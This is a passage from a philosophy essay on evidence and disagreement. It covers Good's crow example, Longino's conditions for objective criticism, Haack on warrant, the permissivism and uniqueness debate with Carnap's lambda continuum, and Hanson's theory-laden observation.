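| White crows | 0 | 1 |
| Other birds | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance that a random bird is a black crow | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
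| Chance that a random crow is black | 1 | 1,000/1,001 |

Somebody picks a bird at random from all the birds in the world, and it is a black crow. This was about ten times as likely in the second world, so the likelihood ratio for "all crows are black" is about 0.1. The black crow is therefore strong evidence that there is a white one, and a person who was 50% confident that all crows were black should now be only about 9% confident.

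Suppose instead that the person had picked the bird only from among crows. A black one would be certain in the first world and very slightly less than certain in the second. The ratio is then 1.001, so the same bird very slightly supports the hypothesis that all crows are black. Good explains that when the bird is picked from among all birds, almost all the information lies in its being a crow, because crows are so much more common in the second world.

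Two people who disagreed about how the bird was chosen would take it as evidence for conflicting hypotheses, as Longino says people do. Yet each could start from the other's assumption and calculate the same answer as the other, because they disagree only about the fact of how the bird was chosen.

In *The White Shoe*, Hempel (1967) replied that he had meant that "this is a crow and it is black" supports the hypothesis when considered by itself, whereas Good had added a great deal of information about the two worlds. Good then tried to do without the extra information. He imagined an infinitely intelligent newborn baby who thinks it very unlikely that there are any crows. The baby is nearly certain that all crows are black, because the claim is trivially true if there are none. But if crows do exist, they might well come in several colours, so discovering a black one should make the baby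 *less* confident.

Fitelson (2006), in *The Paradox of Confirmation*, isn't convinced by Good's example of the baby, because Good had no theory of what evidence supports when there is no background information. But Hempel's formal theory conflicts with his own warning that extra information can make a difference, since it implies that an observation that supports a hypothesis by itself must go on supporting it whatever else one learns. Fitelson recommends treating support as always relative to a background. This seems right, since people always reason from some background.

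The crow example is unusually easy because the background specifies how many birds of each kind there are. Historians studying Truman's motives have no comparable numbers. They could agree on all the background facts and still disagree about how strongly a document supports a conclusion, perhaps because they have different priors.

### What supports the background

It is often easy to find out whose background beliefs are better. Kelly points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this relativity is harmless in such cases, like that of the doctor and the woman who had never heard of Koplik spots. The dispute about the crow would end if both sides asked whoever picked the bird, and the men in the hallway could look for Jones.

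Disagreement is harder to resolve when each side has some defence of its own background beliefs. Metals gain weight when they turn into a calx, which is strange if they are losing phlogiston. This seems to be good evidence against Priestley's background belief only if we also assume that losing a substance makes a thing lighter. Some defenders of phlogiston rejected that assumption and suggested that phlogiston had negative weight, which illustrates Longino's regress. Their reply also shows that keeping a background belief may require accepting less plausible claims, since a substance with negative weight is much harder to reconcile with everything else known about matter.

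Haack compares evidence to a crossword puzzle. An entry is more plausible if it fits its clue, and also if it fits the entries that cross it, which depend partly on their own clues. The entries support one another, but this isn't viciously circular, because the clues don't need support from any entry. She thinks experience plays the part of the clues. Someone who sees a glass of water has some reason to believe that there is one, because people learn the words "glass of water" partly by seeing such things. The viewer can still be wrong, and other beliefs can strengthen or weaken the reason, but the viewer doesn't need to prove a background theory first.

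The comparison also suggests that a divided group can still rely on what its competing beliefs have in common. If some people working on a crossword think 4 across is "intent" and others think it is "intern", they can all use the first four letters. Haack proposes treating a scientific community's evidence in much the same way, by including the claim that one or other of the disputed beliefs is true. The community can then draw any conclusion that follows whichever of the beliefs is true, without first settling the dispute.

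In practice, the regress often ends at something both sides accept. Two doctors who disagree about the spots may both trust the laboratory test. But a shared belief can be false, and nobody in the dispute has any reason to question it.

Longino later used the gap between evidence and hypothesis to argue that social values influence science. In a well-known example from human evolution, chipped stones can fit an account in which men's hunting led to tool use, cooperation and greater intelligence, or a rival account that gives the main role to women's gathering. The stones and fossils alone aren't enough to show which account is right. In *The gap and the error arguments for values in science*, Stamenkovic separates two problems that philosophers tend to treat as one. The first is that scientists may not know which of their assumptions to give up when a prediction fails, and the second is that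 an observation that fits one theory may fit others equally well.

Longino's examples are mostly of the second kind, which Stamenkovic thinks is much less common in practice. Scientists usually have too few hypotheses that explain the data. If so, rival accounts that fit the data equally well are possible in principle but fairly rare. They may be more common in subjects such as human evolution, where the evidence is thin.

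When the evidence leaves a question open, people also aren't entitled to settle it by what they would like to be true. Roush (2007), in *Constructive Empiricism and the Role of Social Values in Science*, quotes Haack's objection that the desirability of a state of affairs can't be evidence that it is real. Roush accepts this but proposes that when two background assumptions fit the observable evidence equally well, scientists may let their values decide which one to *work with*, as long as they don't take this as a reason to *believe* it. Longino rejects the proposal, partly because she doubts that scientists can keep the two kinds of consideration apart. She may well be right about that, but it would be a reason to have someone else check their assumptions, and it wouldn't make their preferences evidence.

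### Public evidence

An older way to make evidence objective is to require that other people can observe it. Robert Boyle, a founder of the Royal Society, wanted groups of people to witness experiments. Three centuries later, Hempel required that scientific claims be testable by evidence that different observers can obtain and that "does not depend essentially on the observer".

The logical positivists, who wanted to base science on observation and logic, argued for years about "protocol sentences", their name for the basic reports of observation. Rudolf Carnap at first took these sentences to describe a person's own sensations, which nobody else can check. Under the influence of Otto Neurath and Karl Popper, he decided that they should describe public objects and events, in words like "blue" and "hard" that any competent speaker could apply.

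Requiring all evidence to be public is too strict, since it excludes private experiences such as headaches. Alvin Goldman has also pointed out that some research in cognitive science relies on people's reports of their own experience. Many of the positivists accepted the exclusion of private experience and became behaviourists, which is a lot to accept for the sake of a definition of evidence.

The rule is more reasonable as a safeguard. In 1988 Jacques Benveniste's laboratory reported that an extremely dilute solution of the kind used in homeopathy affected human blood cells. According to Haack, a single member of the laboratory seems to have made all the supporting observations. Benveniste maintained that she was an unusually talented observer. A team sent by the journal *Nature* decided that the effect was an illusion. A result that only one person can produce might still be genuine, but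 others have little reason to rely on it.

Public access to the data doesn't solve Longino's problem. Anyone could examine Priestley's gas, yet Lavoisier disagreed with him about what it was. People can also check each other's observations while sharing a mistaken belief about what those observations indicate.

### Four conditions for effective criticism

Longino's remedy is to make the background beliefs public as well. In 1979 she said that being objective involves both reasoning consistently from one's own assumptions and stating them so that others can evaluate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* traces the general idea back to John Stuart Mill, who thought that only critical discussion can assure people that their beliefs are justified.

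A powerful group can impose its assumptions on everyone else in a discussion, so Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, sets four conditions that a community has to meet. It needs recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences. Its beliefs have to change over time in response to that criticism, because tolerating critics isn't enough. It needs public standards that critics can appeal to, though people may also criticise and revise those standards. Finally, its members must have equal intellectual authority, so that agreement can't result from political or economic power or from excluding dissenters.

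The last condition, which Longino later called "tempered equality" (Rolin 2021), doesn't give everyone an equal say on every question regardless of training or record. Longino also held that effective criticism needs a diversity of perspectives, because people rarely notice an assumption that everyone around them shares. Researchers who all assumed that hunting drove human evolution could interpret chipped stones as hunting tools without realising they were making an assumption. Once other researchers proposed that gathering was more important, the assumption became visible, though this didn't settle which account was right.

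Justin Biddle objects that the account isn't really social. He argues that if it requires people who are completely open to criticism, they could in principle criticise their own beliefs without help. Eigi (2015), in *On the social nature of objectivity*, replies that even such people would need a community. This is plausible, because someone willing to give up an assumption may still be unable to think of an alternative.

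Hicks, in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, asks whether the demand for diversity obliges scientific communities to cultivate racist and sexist scientists, since they too would bring a different perspective. Hicks's example is Nazi race science. The usual answer is that such people don't respond to criticism and so fail Longino's second condition. Hicks thinks this answer misses what is wrong with them, and that their moral views are enough reason to marginalise them.

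Hicks may be right about how to treat Nazis, but the usual answer does identify a separate failing that the Holocaust denier shares. A community that has answered his criticisms many times has met Longino's conditions, even if he still disagrees. But someone has to judge whether the answers were good, and people who disagree about the evidence may disagree about that too.

### How a community decides what evidence to collect

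Communities also influence evidence by deciding what to look for. As Kelly explains, scientists choosing between two theories design an experiment for which the theories predict different results. If the second theory had been different, they would have done a different experiment and would now have different evidence.

In the late nineteenth century, for example, most physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the ether. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the earth's motion through it by comparing the speed of light beams sent out at right angles to each other. This comparison made sense only because they expected the ether to affect the speeds, but they found no significant difference. Some physicists kept the ether and explained the result by supposing that moving objects contract, or that the earth drags the ether along with it. On Einstein's theory,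 there was no ether to detect. Michelson and Morley's beliefs determined which experiment they did, but not its result.

Sometimes the choice of what to measure leaves a gap in the evidence. Haack describes the dispute over a Martian meteorite found in Antarctica in 1984. In 1996 scientists reported that it contained polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons (PAHs), which decaying organisms can leave behind, and tiny crystals shaped like those that bacteria make. They admitted that neither finding was conclusive, but thought that early life on Mars was the simplest explanation of both. Two years later, new studies compared organic material in the meteorite with material in the ice around it and found that a significant amount was contamination from Earth, but they didn't examine the PAHs.

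There is no sign that anyone hid anything. But someone who knew only that new studies had found contamination might think the studies had refuted the case for life, even though nobody had tested the molecules that case mainly relied on.

Selective collection makes a community's total evidence depend on its interests, but it doesn't change the relation between evidence and hypothesis. The contamination results support the same hypotheses regardless of who ordered them. Two communities with different interests could each respond correctly to their own evidence and still reach opposite conclusions, because they have different evidence.

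Lee and Schunn point out that questioning a background assumption can lead scientists to gather new data or use new methods. Disagreement may also motivate people to do this work. Bonomi (2025), in *Team Disagreement and Productive Persuasion*, presents a mathematical model of a team that uses a method of uncertain value over two periods. The harder the members work in the first period, the more likely they are to succeed, and a success reveals to all of them how good the method is. An optimist expects that a success would convince her sceptical colleagues and make them work harder later, so she has a reason to work harder now. A sceptic expects a success to disappoint the optimists, so he works less.

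Suppose a success is worth 0.4 to each of two colleagues if the method is good and 0.1 if it is poor, and they care equally about both periods. Bonomi's equations then imply that someone who is 90% confident in the method adds 47 percentage points to the chance of an early success if her colleague is only 10% confident, compared with 38 if he is as confident as she is. The sceptical colleague adds 11 points, compared with 14 if he worked with another sceptic. Together, the disagreeing pair have a 58% chance of an early success, compared with 57% for two people who are each 50% confident.

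The difference is small in this example, and when only one method is available, the most productive team is made up only of optimists. Disagreement helps more when there are two equally good methods and each member of a pair prefers a different one. Such a pair produces more on average than any pair that agrees.

The model gives some support to the idea that open disagreement leads people to produce more evidence. But it assumes that everyone who sees a success draws the same correct conclusion from it, whereas Priestley and Lavoisier drew different conclusions from the same results. A sceptic who can explain away every success won't be convinced by more of them, and an optimist who knows this has less reason to produce more evidence.

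### Whether acceptance makes a claim warranted

Haack's main objection to social accounts of science is that a community can accept a claim without having good evidence for it. She distinguishes the confidence people have in a claim from its *warrant*, which is how good their evidence for it is. Warrant depends on how strongly the evidence supports the claim, how secure that evidence is in its own right, and how much of the relevant evidence it includes. Ideally, people's confidence would match the warrant, but it can be too high or too low.

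For Haack, warrant is relative to the evidence a person or group has at a given time, but the quality of that evidence doesn't depend on what they think of it. For example, Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in the journal of a local scientific society, where they went unread for decades. During that time his theory was better warranted for him than for anyone else, and his evidence was no weaker because the wider scientific community didn't accept the theory.

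Longino agrees that acceptance isn't enough for knowledge. Wray (1999), in *A Defense of Longino's Social Epistemology*, notes that she criticises sociologists of science for reducing knowledge to whatever people believe or accept. On her account, a consensus counts as knowledge only if the community has reached it through criticism that meets her four conditions. A consensus reached by ignoring dissenters fails this test. She could therefore say that the neglect of Mendel was a failure of the community.

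Philip Kitcher still considers Longino's view a form of relativism, because he thinks that nobody can know something false, and Longino doesn't require knowledge to be true. Wray reports that for her it is enough if a representation of some part of the world fits what people observe and gives them a framework for further research and practical projects. This is a constraint, since a community can't make a theory fit the observations by agreeing that it does. But it is weaker than truth, because an open and self-critical community might accept a false claim that fits everything anyone has observed.

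Longino's conditions are better as a test of when to trust a community than as a definition of good evidence. A consensus that has survived criticism from many directions is more likely to be right, because somebody would probably have exposed a bad assumption. But criticism helps only because there is something for critics to get right. If good evidence were whatever survives criticism, Mendel would have had no good evidence about his peas until others had read and argued about his results. It is more natural to say that he had it all along, and the botanists who eventually read his paper discovered how good it was.

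## The view that rational people may draw different conclusions from the same evidence

Jurors hear the same evidence and argue about it for hours, so by the end they have few facts or assumptions left to share. Sometimes they still disagree about whether the defendant is guilty. In 2001 the philosopher Gideon Rosen wrote that it should be obvious that a jury can divide over a difficult case without anyone being unreasonable.

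Permissivists agree with Rosen. They deny the uniqueness thesis, holding that some evidence allows more than one rational attitude to the same claim. They needn't think all evidence is like this. Hardly anyone thinks, for example, that people are free to choose how confident to be that a fair coin will land heads.

The jury example supports permissivism less than it seems to. Smith (2023), in *Permissivism*, reports Nathan Ballantyne's warning that philosophers usually describe the people in such examples as thoughtful and competent, so readers may only be judging that the jurors are reasonable people. Reasonable people can still misjudge a particular case. A permissivist therefore has to explain how two jurors who disagree could both be judging this case rationally.

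### What else belief might depend on

Most permissivists hold that what it is rational to believe depends on some further factor as well as the evidence. This factor can differ between people without anyone making a mistake, so rational people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

Kelly suggests that the further factor may be how a person balances two goals that William James distinguished, believing truths and avoiding errors. Suppose two jurors are both 75% confident that the defendant is guilty. One thinks a false belief is twice as bad as a true belief is good. For her, believing is better than suspending judgement when her confidence is above about 67%, so she believes he is guilty. The other thinks a false belief is four times as bad, which raises the threshold to 80%, so he suspends judgement. Kelly thinks more than one such balance is rational.

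These two jurors agree about the evidence. They have the same credence and differ only about how high a credence has to be for belief. Someone who thinks evidence is objective could accept that difference.

Subjective Bayesians allow a deeper difference, because they let people start with different priors and so reach different credences from the same evidence. Titelbaum and Kopec defend a general view of this kind in *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently*. They think evidence usually supports a hypothesis only relative to a method of reasoning, and that several methods are rational. They therefore think that in many cases there is no single correct credence. This differs from the view that the evidence supports a credence of exactly 0.7, but that a person who settles on 0.68 is close enough to count as rational.

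Titelbaum's reason comes from Goodman's "grue". If evidence supports conclusions independently of anyone's method, the rules for what it supports must treat "green" differently from "grue". But people would have to know which word to prefer before they could learn anything from observing emeralds, so they couldn't discover this by observation. Either they can know it without observation, or they can't tell what their evidence supports. Titelbaum finds both options too extreme. Defenders of uniqueness may accept one of them, and Williamson already accepts that people can be wrong about what their evidence is.

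### How much freedom

Roger White used the term "extreme permissivism" for the view that the same evidence can make it rational either to believe a claim or to believe its opposite. Moderate permissivism allows a choice only between believing a claim and suspending judgement, or between disbelieving it and suspending judgement. A version about credences might allow both 0.7 and 0.75. Kelly's appeal to James supports only moderate permissivism, because nobody who thinks a false belief is at least as bad as a true belief is good will believe something that is probably false.

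Many permissivists hold that different people can rationally respond to the same evidence in different ways, but that each person has only one rational response. Jackson and LaFore (2024), in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, explain that this can happen when the evidence alone leaves a question open but the evidence together with a person's standards settles it for her. Other permissivists think that a single person can have more than one rational response even given her standards.

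### Carnap's continuum

Rudolf Carnap's later work provides an exact example. In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952) he replaced his single formula for learning from experience with a whole family of them. Suppose a trial can end in success or failure, and s of the first n trials have succeeded. The probability that the next one succeeds is then

(s + λ/2) / (n + λ)

The number λ (lambda) measures caution. A person who uses the formula reasons as if she had already seen λ extra trials, half of them successes. After 8 successes in 10 trials, someone with a λ of 2 gives the next success a probability of 9/12, or 0.75. Someone with a λ of 10 gives it 13/20, or 0.65. (The method that gave a probability of 3/4 to a third green emerald has a λ of 2.)

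The extreme values of λ are easy to object to. With a λ of 0, a person who had seen one success in one trial would be certain of another. With an infinite λ, the probability would always be 0.5, and nobody could learn anything. These objections don't rule out the many values in between.

Carnap worked out which value of λ gives the smallest average squared error for each long-run rate of success. With two possible outcomes, a λ of 2 does best if about 79% or 21% of trials succeed in the long run, and a λ of 10 does best if about 65% or 35% do. The best value therefore depends on the rate that the two people are trying to estimate.

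Other evidence sometimes helps in choosing λ. Most coins are very nearly fair, so anyone tossing an ordinary coin should use a large λ. But people learned this from earlier tosses, and they already needed some value of λ to learn from those. It is hard to see what could make exactly one starting value rational, and this is probably the best argument for permissivism about credences.

A difference in caution, represented by λ, does not support extreme permissivism. For any finite λ, the probability of another success is above 0.5 whenever more than half the trials have succeeded. Two people who differ only in caution can therefore never disagree about which outcome is more likely. If belief requires a credence of 0.7, the bolder person believes that the next trial will succeed and the more cautious one suspends judgement.

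### White's pills

In *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005), White directs his objections to permissivism mainly at the extreme version. He imagines someone who has no evidence about a claim and randomly takes one of two pills, one that would make her believe the claim and one that would make her believe its opposite. If she remembers how she came by her new belief, she can't reasonably keep it, because she has no reason to think it is more likely to be true than its opposite.

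Now suppose she is a juror who has studied the evidence and thinks it would be equally rational to conclude that the defendant is guilty or innocent. She concludes that he is guilty. White argues that since the evidence didn't determine her conclusion, something with no bearing on his guilt must have. If she only wants to get the verdict right, it is unclear why weighing the evidence was better than taking a pill. Her position seems incoherent, because she believes he is guilty while thinking his innocence is just as likely.

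White adds that if both beliefs would be rational, there should be nothing wrong with her causing herself to hold either one. She could then apparently believe that the man is guilty on weekdays and innocent at weekends, without learning anything new.

Moderate permissivism is much easier to defend. A juror who believes the defendant is guilty, and is 75% confident of it, can accept that a more cautious juror would rationally suspend judgement. The first juror still thinks guilt is three times as likely as innocence.

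### Two graduate schools

A permissivist might reply that nobody chooses a way of reasoning as they would choose a pill. But White also considers a student choosing between two graduate schools. She knows that one would give her standards on which her present evidence supports a claim, and the other would give her standards on which it supports the opposite. Both sets of standards are supposed to be rational.

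Something like this does happen. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford, as he had, mostly accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it.

Suppose the student is now 50% confident of the claim, and would become 90% confident at the first school and 10% confident at the second. She chooses the first because it offers more money. Normally, someone who knows that she will rationally be 90% confident next year, without having forgotten anything, has good reason to be 90% confident already. If that applies here, accepting the offer gives her a reason to believe the claim, even though the money has nothing to do with whether it is true. If she stays at 50%, she has to regard her future opinion as both rational and too confident, and her education begins to look like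 something that will change her opinion without making it more accurate.

Luck can't be the whole problem, because it also affects what evidence people have. As Titelbaum and Kopec point out, White isn't troubled that he learned David Hume was born in 1711 by opening a book at random. They think White treats the two kinds of luck differently because he assumes that evidence usually points to the truth but that choosing between rational standards would be no better than tossing a coin.

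### Trusting one's own standards

Schoenfield (2014) defends permissivism in *Permission to Believe* and thinks that accepting it should ease some worries about such influences on belief. On her account, as Smith explains it, a person with rational standards is confident that they lead to the truth more reliably than other standards. The juror who believes the defendant is guilty can therefore think that a juror with other standards is rational but probably wrong. Unlike this juror, the person who took the pill had no view about which pill was the better guide.

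Carnap's formulas show how this removes the incoherence. A person with a λ of 2 calculates from her own initial probabilities that a λ of 2 will produce the smallest errors on average, while a person with a λ of 10 calculates from his that a λ of 10 will. Each has a consistent reason to prefer their own method, but that reason should not persuade the other person.

Schoenfield admits that people have no reason independent of their standards to think those standards are better than the alternatives. Robert Mark Simpson objects that this only moves the arbitrariness from the belief to the standards. Ru Ye adds that if someone did find an independent reason, it would suggest that her standards really were better, which permissivists don't want to say. Jackson reports both objections in *Permissivist Evidentialism* and recommends admitting that there may be something arbitrary about a rational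 belief.

Smith also objects that someone who must always consider her own standards the most reliable can never seriously question them. David Christensen finds it odd to think that other people have responded rationally to the evidence and are still less likely to be right, as if there were a better way to reach the truth than responding rationally.

The reply is also of limited use to the student. If her present standards support 50% confidence in the claim, and she trusts them, she should expect either school to make her judgement of it worse. Perhaps she should think so, but she would then have to regard her training as harmful in this respect, even though everyone who completes it is rational.

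### Ten equally reliable people

Titelbaum and Kopec's reply doesn't require anyone to think their own method of reasoning is the best. In their example, ten people in a room have the same evidence about a series of claims, but each reasons about it differently. On every claim, nine of them reach one conclusion and the tenth reaches the opposite, and the nine are always right. Nobody can predict who the tenth will be, and in the long run each person is wrong 10% of the time.

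Each person is therefore right 90% of the time. Titelbaum and Kopec think each person may believe what their own method recommends, even while knowing that someone else in the room has rationally reached the opposite conclusion. Even someone who acquired her method by pure luck has a 90% chance of being right, compared with 50% for White's pills. They compare assuming otherwise to concluding that a jellybean drawn at random from a bin is equally likely to be red or green because the bin contains at least one of each.

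Equally reliable methods can sometimes disagree. The research groups whose climate predictions inform the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change have been suggested as a real example, since they use different methods of analysis and each group seems to be generally reliable.

A defender of uniqueness can accept all this and reply that the ten people have different evidence, because each knows what her own method concluded but not what the others' methods did. This is a good reply. A stranger who knew the group's record and learned only that the third person in the room believed a certain claim should also be 90% confident of it. A verdict from someone who is right 90% of the time seems to support 90% confidence for anyone who knows about it, whatever method they use.

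The room also differs from Rosen's jury. If twelve jurors split six to six over whether the man did it, exactly half of them are wrong, however good their records are. A juror who knows about the split can't cite her usual reliability as a reason to think she is in the correct half. Titelbaum and Kopec agree that people may have to change their minds once they compare conclusions, so their reply to White works best for people who haven't yet compared them.

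Smith and Stewart Cohen concede more to White. They think that evidence can permit different attitudes, but that a person can't rationally keep her own belief once she recognises that an incompatible one would be equally rational. Other people, with different evidence, may still recognise that the case is permissive. Their view avoids the incoherence, but it is little help to jurors who know they disagree and hope that they can all keep their beliefs.

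### Where the freedom ends

Permissivists usually argue from examples. Forrester, in *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support*, replies that anyone who thinks that some evidence is permissive and some isn't must explain the difference. They must also explain why the range of rational credences ends where it does in each case. If some evidence allows any credence from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, they must explain why 0.8 is rational and 0.800001 isn't. Permissivists often say that sparse or complicated evidence contains too little information to fix a single credence, but here it apparently contains enough to fix two exact limits.

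Subjective Bayesians who require only consistency hold that rationality dictates how confident a person should be only in logical truths and contradictions. On this view, a person with suitable priors could rationally be almost certain that the moon is made of cheese. Permissivists who appeal to standards can count such a person as irrational, but then they have to say which standards are rational. For example, someone who allows any λ from 2 to 10 has to explain what is wrong with 10.1.

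Forrester also describes two related objections to ranges of this kind. Sophie Horowitz argues that they break the link between rationality and accuracy. If the permitted range is 0.6 to 0.8, a person with a credence of 0.79 must expect 0.81, which is irrational, to be more accurate than 0.61, which is rational. Moving to 0.81 would raise that person's expected squared error by only 0.0004, while moving to 0.61 would raise it by 0.0324. Ginger Schultheis argues that since nobody knows exactly where the range ends, a person near the end should instead choose a credence that she knows is rational. The credence at the end would then not be rational.

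The natural reply is that the limits are vague, as they are for words like "heap". Forrester rejects this, arguing that when one option is clearly permissible and another is borderline, people should always choose the clear one, so the borderline option isn't really permissible. Forrester accepts that this argument rules out vagueness about what is permissible in any domain. That is hard to accept, because it is all right to telephone a neighbour at eight in the evening and not at three in the morning, but surely there is no exact second at which it stops being all right.

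Permissivists could say instead that the range of rational credences has exact limits that nobody knows. Forrester answers that it would then be simpler to suppose that there is one rational credence and that nobody knows it.

Forrester's demand is fair, and it shows that permissivists need more than examples. But it gives little reason to think that uniqueness is in a better position, because its defenders have no general account of what determines the one rational credence. If Carnap's formulas are the model, they must explain why λ should be 2 and not 2.1.

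### Which way the evidence points

White also argues against extreme permissivism on the ground that evidence supports a given conclusion for everyone or for no one. Permissivists reject this premise because they think support depends on a person's standards. In *Extreme Permissivism Revisited*, Tokhadze (2022) tries to reach the same result from a premise they might accept, relational objectivity. This is the claim that interpretation doesn't affect whether evidence is more probable if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. On this view, people with the same background evidence may have different priors and disagree about how far the likelihood ratio is from 1, but they can't rationally disagree about whether it is above 1.

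Suppose two detectives with the same evidence have suspended judgement about whether John committed a crime. They learn a new fact, and one comes to believe that he did it while the other comes to believe that he didn't. The fact must have raised the first detective's credence in John's guilt and lowered the second's. By Bayes's rule, the likelihood ratio was above 1 for the first and below 1 for the second, which relational objectivity rules out.

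Milder disagreements can remain even when people agree on how strong the evidence is. Tokhadze imagines two detectives, Salome and Naomi, whose prior probabilities for John's guilt are 0.25 and 0.4. When both think a new fact is four times as likely given guilt as given innocence, Salome's probability rises to 0.57 and Naomi's to 0.73. If belief requires a probability of 0.7, Naomi will believe that John is guilty and Salome will suspend judgement.

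The argument doesn't apply to people whose priors were far apart, like the doctors inside and outside a measles outbreak. Tokhadze leaves such people out because permissivists generally want to explain disagreement by different ways of assessing evidence rather than by convictions people held before seeing it.

A more serious difficulty is that a hypothesis can often be false in several ways. If a coin is fair, the probability of exactly eight heads in ten tosses is about 4.4%. If it is unfair, the probability depends on its bias. Suppose an unfair coin must land heads either 80% or 20% of the time. Someone who thinks these biases are equally likely gives eight heads a probability of about 15% if the coin is unfair, so for her the result counts against fairness. Someone who is 95% sure that an unfair coin would favour tails gives it only about 1.5%, so for him the same result counts in favour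 of fairness. They agree about how each kind of coin behaves and differ only in their priors.

Tokhadze recognises that likelihoods can depend on priors in this way, and replies that if the evidence doesn't determine even whether it supports a hypothesis or counts against it, nobody should form a belief from it. But a permissivist who thinks both priors are rational will say that both people have reasoned correctly, and that telling them to suspend judgement assumes they haven't. Relational objectivity is most plausible when the alternatives are definite and people know how probable the evidence is on each, as when medical records show how often a rash appears with and without a disease. However, few people would have expected opposite conclusions to be rational in such cases anyway.

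### More than one rational option for one person

*In Defense of Intrapersonal Permissivism* (2026) argues that there is only a marginal gap between allowing rational people to differ and allowing one person several rational options. One of its two arguments turns cases of reasonable disagreement between peers into cases about a single person. The other adapts the "small improvement" argument from rational choice theory. Suppose a scientist is comparing a simple theory with one that fits the data better, and can't say that either is better overall. If the two were exactly tied, making the simple theory slightly simpler would put it ahead. If she still can't say which is better after that change, they weren't tied, and her standards don't rank them.

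This makes it harder to claim that a person's standards always settle what she should believe. But she could suspend judgement, as Feldman would recommend, so it doesn't follow that she may believe whichever theory she likes.

Elizabeth Jackson had already defended this kind of freedom in *A Defense of Intrapersonal Belief Permissivism*, partly by arguing that some beliefs are better than rationality requires, just as some good deeds go beyond duty. Her more recent chapter uses an example from Blake Roeber, in which someone reading an eye chart finds the top lines easy and the bottom lines a blur. For a letter somewhere in the middle, she can rationally either believe that it is a D or withhold judgement. Jackson accepts that this choice is arbitrary, but compares it to taking an orange instead of a banana, which is also arbitrary but not irrational.

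The comparison is imperfect because two fruits can both be good, but a belief and its opposite can't both be true. Jackson replies that two attitudes can still be equally good ways of pursuing the truth when the evidence is complicated. This is persuasive for the eye chart, where the choice is between believing and withholding judgement. It is less persuasive for her example of a juror who can rationally believe either that a man is guilty or that he is innocent, since White can ask again why the juror shouldn't take a pill to choose her belief.

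Kopec gives an example of opposite beliefs that avoid this objection. A scientist with a reliable mind-reading device will put a cat in a box if and only if you believe that he will. Whichever belief you form will be true, so either seems rational. Smith notes that a critic could still recommend suspending judgement, because nothing in the arrangement favours one belief over the other. The example also doesn't help with juries, because a juror's belief doesn't make the defendant guilty.

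### Arguing for permissivism

The philosophers who disagree about permissivism have mostly read the same papers, and neither side has convinced the other. Wilson, in *Is Epistemic Permissivism a Consistent Position to Argue from?*, thinks permissivists should therefore regard their own debate as a case where the same evidence allows more than one rational conclusion. But then their opponents are rational to reject permissivism, and it is unclear why permissivists should try to change their opponents' minds when they have no new evidence to offer.

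Permissivists might say that a new argument counts as new evidence. Wilson replies that jurors and scientists are always giving each other arguments, so on that view hardly anyone would share the same evidence, and permissivists would lose most of their examples.

Wilson doesn't claim that this makes permissivism false, and the tension isn't very serious. A permissivist can think her opponents are rational but mistaken, and want them to believe the truth. She can also point out a consequence of the standards they already have, without giving them new evidence or calling those standards irrational. Defenders of uniqueness also face an awkward result, since they have to say that many well-informed colleagues are either irrational about this question or missing some evidence.

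### What would settle the matter

Sinan Dogramaci and Horowitz try to settle the question by asking why people call beliefs rational. They think the practice encourages everyone to use the same reliable rules, so that people can trust what others tell them. In their view, this works best if only one response to the evidence is rational. Smith replies that the practice may have other purposes, and may not work as well as it could. If several methods are equally reliable, people can trust those who use any of them. Members of a community that uses a variety of methods are also less likely to all go wrong at once.

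The case for this view therefore depends largely on whether people use different methods that are equally reliable. Smith thinks philosophers need evidence from psychology to answer this. Researchers could give people the same information about many questions with known answers, and see whether different methods, correctly applied, do equally well overall but disagree about particular questions. If one method did consistently better than the rest, it would be hard to defend the others as equally rational once people knew this. If several did equally well, defenders of uniqueness would have to explain what a rational method needs besides reliability.

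Such a test would be harder to apply to Truman's motives, because nobody has a list of correct answers about presidents' motives. At most, someone could find out which historians' methods work on questions that later documents have settled, and hope that the same methods work on unsettled questions.

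## The view that observers with different theories do not share the same data

Two microbiologists look at the same slide. One sees a clump of foreign matter left by bad staining, and the other sees a Golgi body, an organ of the cell. A permissivist might say they have the same evidence and reason from it differently. Hanson (1965) asked in *Patterns of Discovery*, first published in 1958, whether such people even begin from the same data.

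Hanson called seeing a "theory-laden" undertaking. Philosophers now use "theory-ladenness" to mean that what people observe, or how they describe it, depends on the theories they hold. If this dependence is strong enough, people with rival theories may have no shared evidence to disagree about.

### Tycho and Kepler at sunrise

Hanson imagines the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. Tycho thinks the sun moves around a stationary earth, and Kepler thinks the earth moves and the sun stays still. Hanson asks whether they see the same thing.

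According to Hanson, when Tycho and Kepler watch the dawn, Tycho sees the sun beginning its daily journey, while Kepler sees the horizon turning away from the sun. In some ways they still share the same data. The same light reaches their eyes, and if each drew a yellow-white disc between the blue sky and the green ground, the drawings could match exactly.

Hanson rejected the obvious reply that these observers see the same thing and interpret it differently. He argued that interpreting is an activity, such as working out that a hazy shape on a foggy morning is a farm machine. But a line drawing of a cube that looked as if it was seen from above can suddenly look as if it is seen from below, though the lines haven't changed and the viewer hasn't reasoned about anything. Similarly, a physicist simply looks and sees an X-ray tube where a child sees a complicated lamp bulb. For Hanson, seeing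 an X-ray tube includes knowing how it will behave, for example that its target will get extremely hot.

Hanson accepted that there is always a prior sense in which the two observers see the same thing, but he thought it was the less useful sense for understanding physics. Norton (2025), in *The Terminal Obsession*, complains that Hanson conflates two meanings of "see", one for what stimulates the eyes and one for what the viewer makes of it. It is unremarkable that two people can look at the same house and only one of them recognise her childhood home.

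Norton's distinction deals with the sunrise, but the cube is harder because its appearance changes while the lines and the viewer's beliefs stay the same. Whether theories can change appearances in this way is a separate question from whether they change what people notice or how they describe what they see.

### Experience, description and attention

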